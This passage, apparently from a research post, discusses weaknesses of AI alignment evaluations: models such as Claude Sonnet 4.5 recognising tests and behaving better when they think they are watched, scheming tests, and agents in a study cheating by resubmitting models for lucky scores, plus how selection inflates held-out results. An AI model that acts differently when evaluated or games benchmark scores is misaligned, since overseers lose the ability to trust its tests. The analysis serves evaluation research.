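Reviewers of alignment tests therefore have to judge realism as well as validity. The scenarios should be far from the training examples but close to situations in real use, so reviewers also need a second set of reference data, taken from real use. They can check realism by mixing test transcripts with real ones and asking people or a strong model to guess which are which. If the judge's AUROC is 0.9, a tested model could probably tell them apart too. A score near 0.5 is more reassuring, but a poor judge would also score near 0.5.

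Realism may not be enough. Another commenter on the same post believes that Gemini 3 often mistakes real use for a test. The commenter gives no measurements, but if this is right, a model might behave well in unusual real situations because it thinks it is being tested, or it might treat real consequences as fictional. Measurements of how often models recognize tests can also conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary from 2026, reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models, but that the results from Petri indicated the opposite and Anthropic believed those results were wrong.

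When their agents worked on larger models and all the failures at once, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more likely to show signs of recognising an evaluation. This check is a sensible addition to any test of alignment training, although it can only catch recognition that a judge can see.

### The dispute over Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models directly on the decisions that matter most, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of the company's control. A commenter replied that Anthropic had already done "exactly" this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that this made the model better at recognising evaluations. The commenter called the held-out set "the whole hard part". The post's author had assumed that the model had seen similar evaluations by accident in pre-training, but accepted the correction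 and concluded that the attempt had largely backfired.

Anthropic's published findings support part of this account. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes experiments on its recognition of evaluations. According to the passage quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model's internal recognition of evaluation scenarios "grew more salient during training" and influenced some of its behaviour, even when it didn't mention a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the experiments and places this growth in post-training. This counts against accidental pre-training as the whole explanation and supports the commenter's view over that of the post's author.

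These findings don't show which part of post-training was responsible. The commenter blames the evaluation-like material, but ordinary training can have the same effect. Apollo compared early and late versions of an OpenAI model from a long period of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Explicit statements about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases, a much larger increase than the anti-scheming training caused. Hobbhahn's later talk suggests that anyone who trains a modern model with reinforcement learning should expect this. The summary of *Can you just train models not to scheme?* gives a range of 54% to 80% for Sonnet 4.5, but either cause could produce a rate that high. Training two copies of a model, one with the evaluation-like scenarios and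 one without, would separate the two causes.

The evidence also doesn't show that the training backfired and made the model worse. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features linked to recognising tests, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. But Transformer reports that it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, which made the ordinary test scores too favourable, but some apparently didn't, at least as far as suppressing those features can show.

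If developers train a model on scenarios that resemble their own alignment tests, those tests are no longer out-of-distribution for the post-training data, and the model may learn the tests' style along with the intended behaviour. Held-out scenarios from other authors help with the first problem, but help with the second only if those authors don't share the same style.

### How a held-out set becomes a development set

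A held-out set can lose its value even if no model trains on it. When a developer compares several versions of a model on the set and keeps the best one, the choice depends partly on which version happened to do well on those particular items. The developer is then using the held-out set as a development set, and the winner's score on it will, on average, overestimate how well that version would do on new items.

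The size of the effect is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose n versions each have a true accuracy p, the set has N items, and the versions' errors are independent. The expected score of the best version is about

$$p + m_n \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where m_n is the average of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 200 items and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points.

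| Versions compared | m_n | Expected score of the best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 53.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 55.4 |
| 150 | 2.64 | 59.3 |

All 150 versions are equally good, so the winner would score about 50% on new items. Real versions share many of their errors, which makes the inflation smaller, and some are better than others, so the choice isn't all luck. But the calculation shows that hiding the items isn't enough, because the developer can make this mistake by seeing only the scores.

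In the August 2026 study, 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating consisted of agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score by chance. One such resubmission, of a method that already worked well, reached the top three for the failure it addressed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that chance also inflates the winning scores, since each is the best of about 150 noisy results.

To decide which method to test on larger models and in the audits, they took the three with the best tuning scores and chose the one that did best on the held-out benchmark. After that, they call the benchmark a validation set (another name for a development set). By the calculation above, choosing among three methods adds only about 3 points to the score. Their main held-out results are for the method with the best tuning score, so this choice does not affect them. The audits were their final test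 because they had not selected anything with them.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to do better on the audits. The researchers kept the data that gave the best Petri result out of more than 50 attempts. That attempt scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri generates new conversations each time, so a model can't memorise them, but Sonnet 5 could still fit its data to patterns in the auditor's conversations and the judge's scoring. To show that the improvement extends beyond Petri, the researchers would need a test with a different auditor and judge.

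Developers can slow this process by fixing the number of evaluations in advance, recording every one, and keeping a reserve set to use once, on the final model. They have less control once other groups use the tests. OpenAI has included the scheming tests in trial evaluations across several companies, which makes the results easier to compare. But a company could add these tests, or scenarios modelled on them, to its post-training data. Evaluators would therefore have to check whether the tests are still OOD for each new model, which they could do only if the company disclosed what it had trained on.
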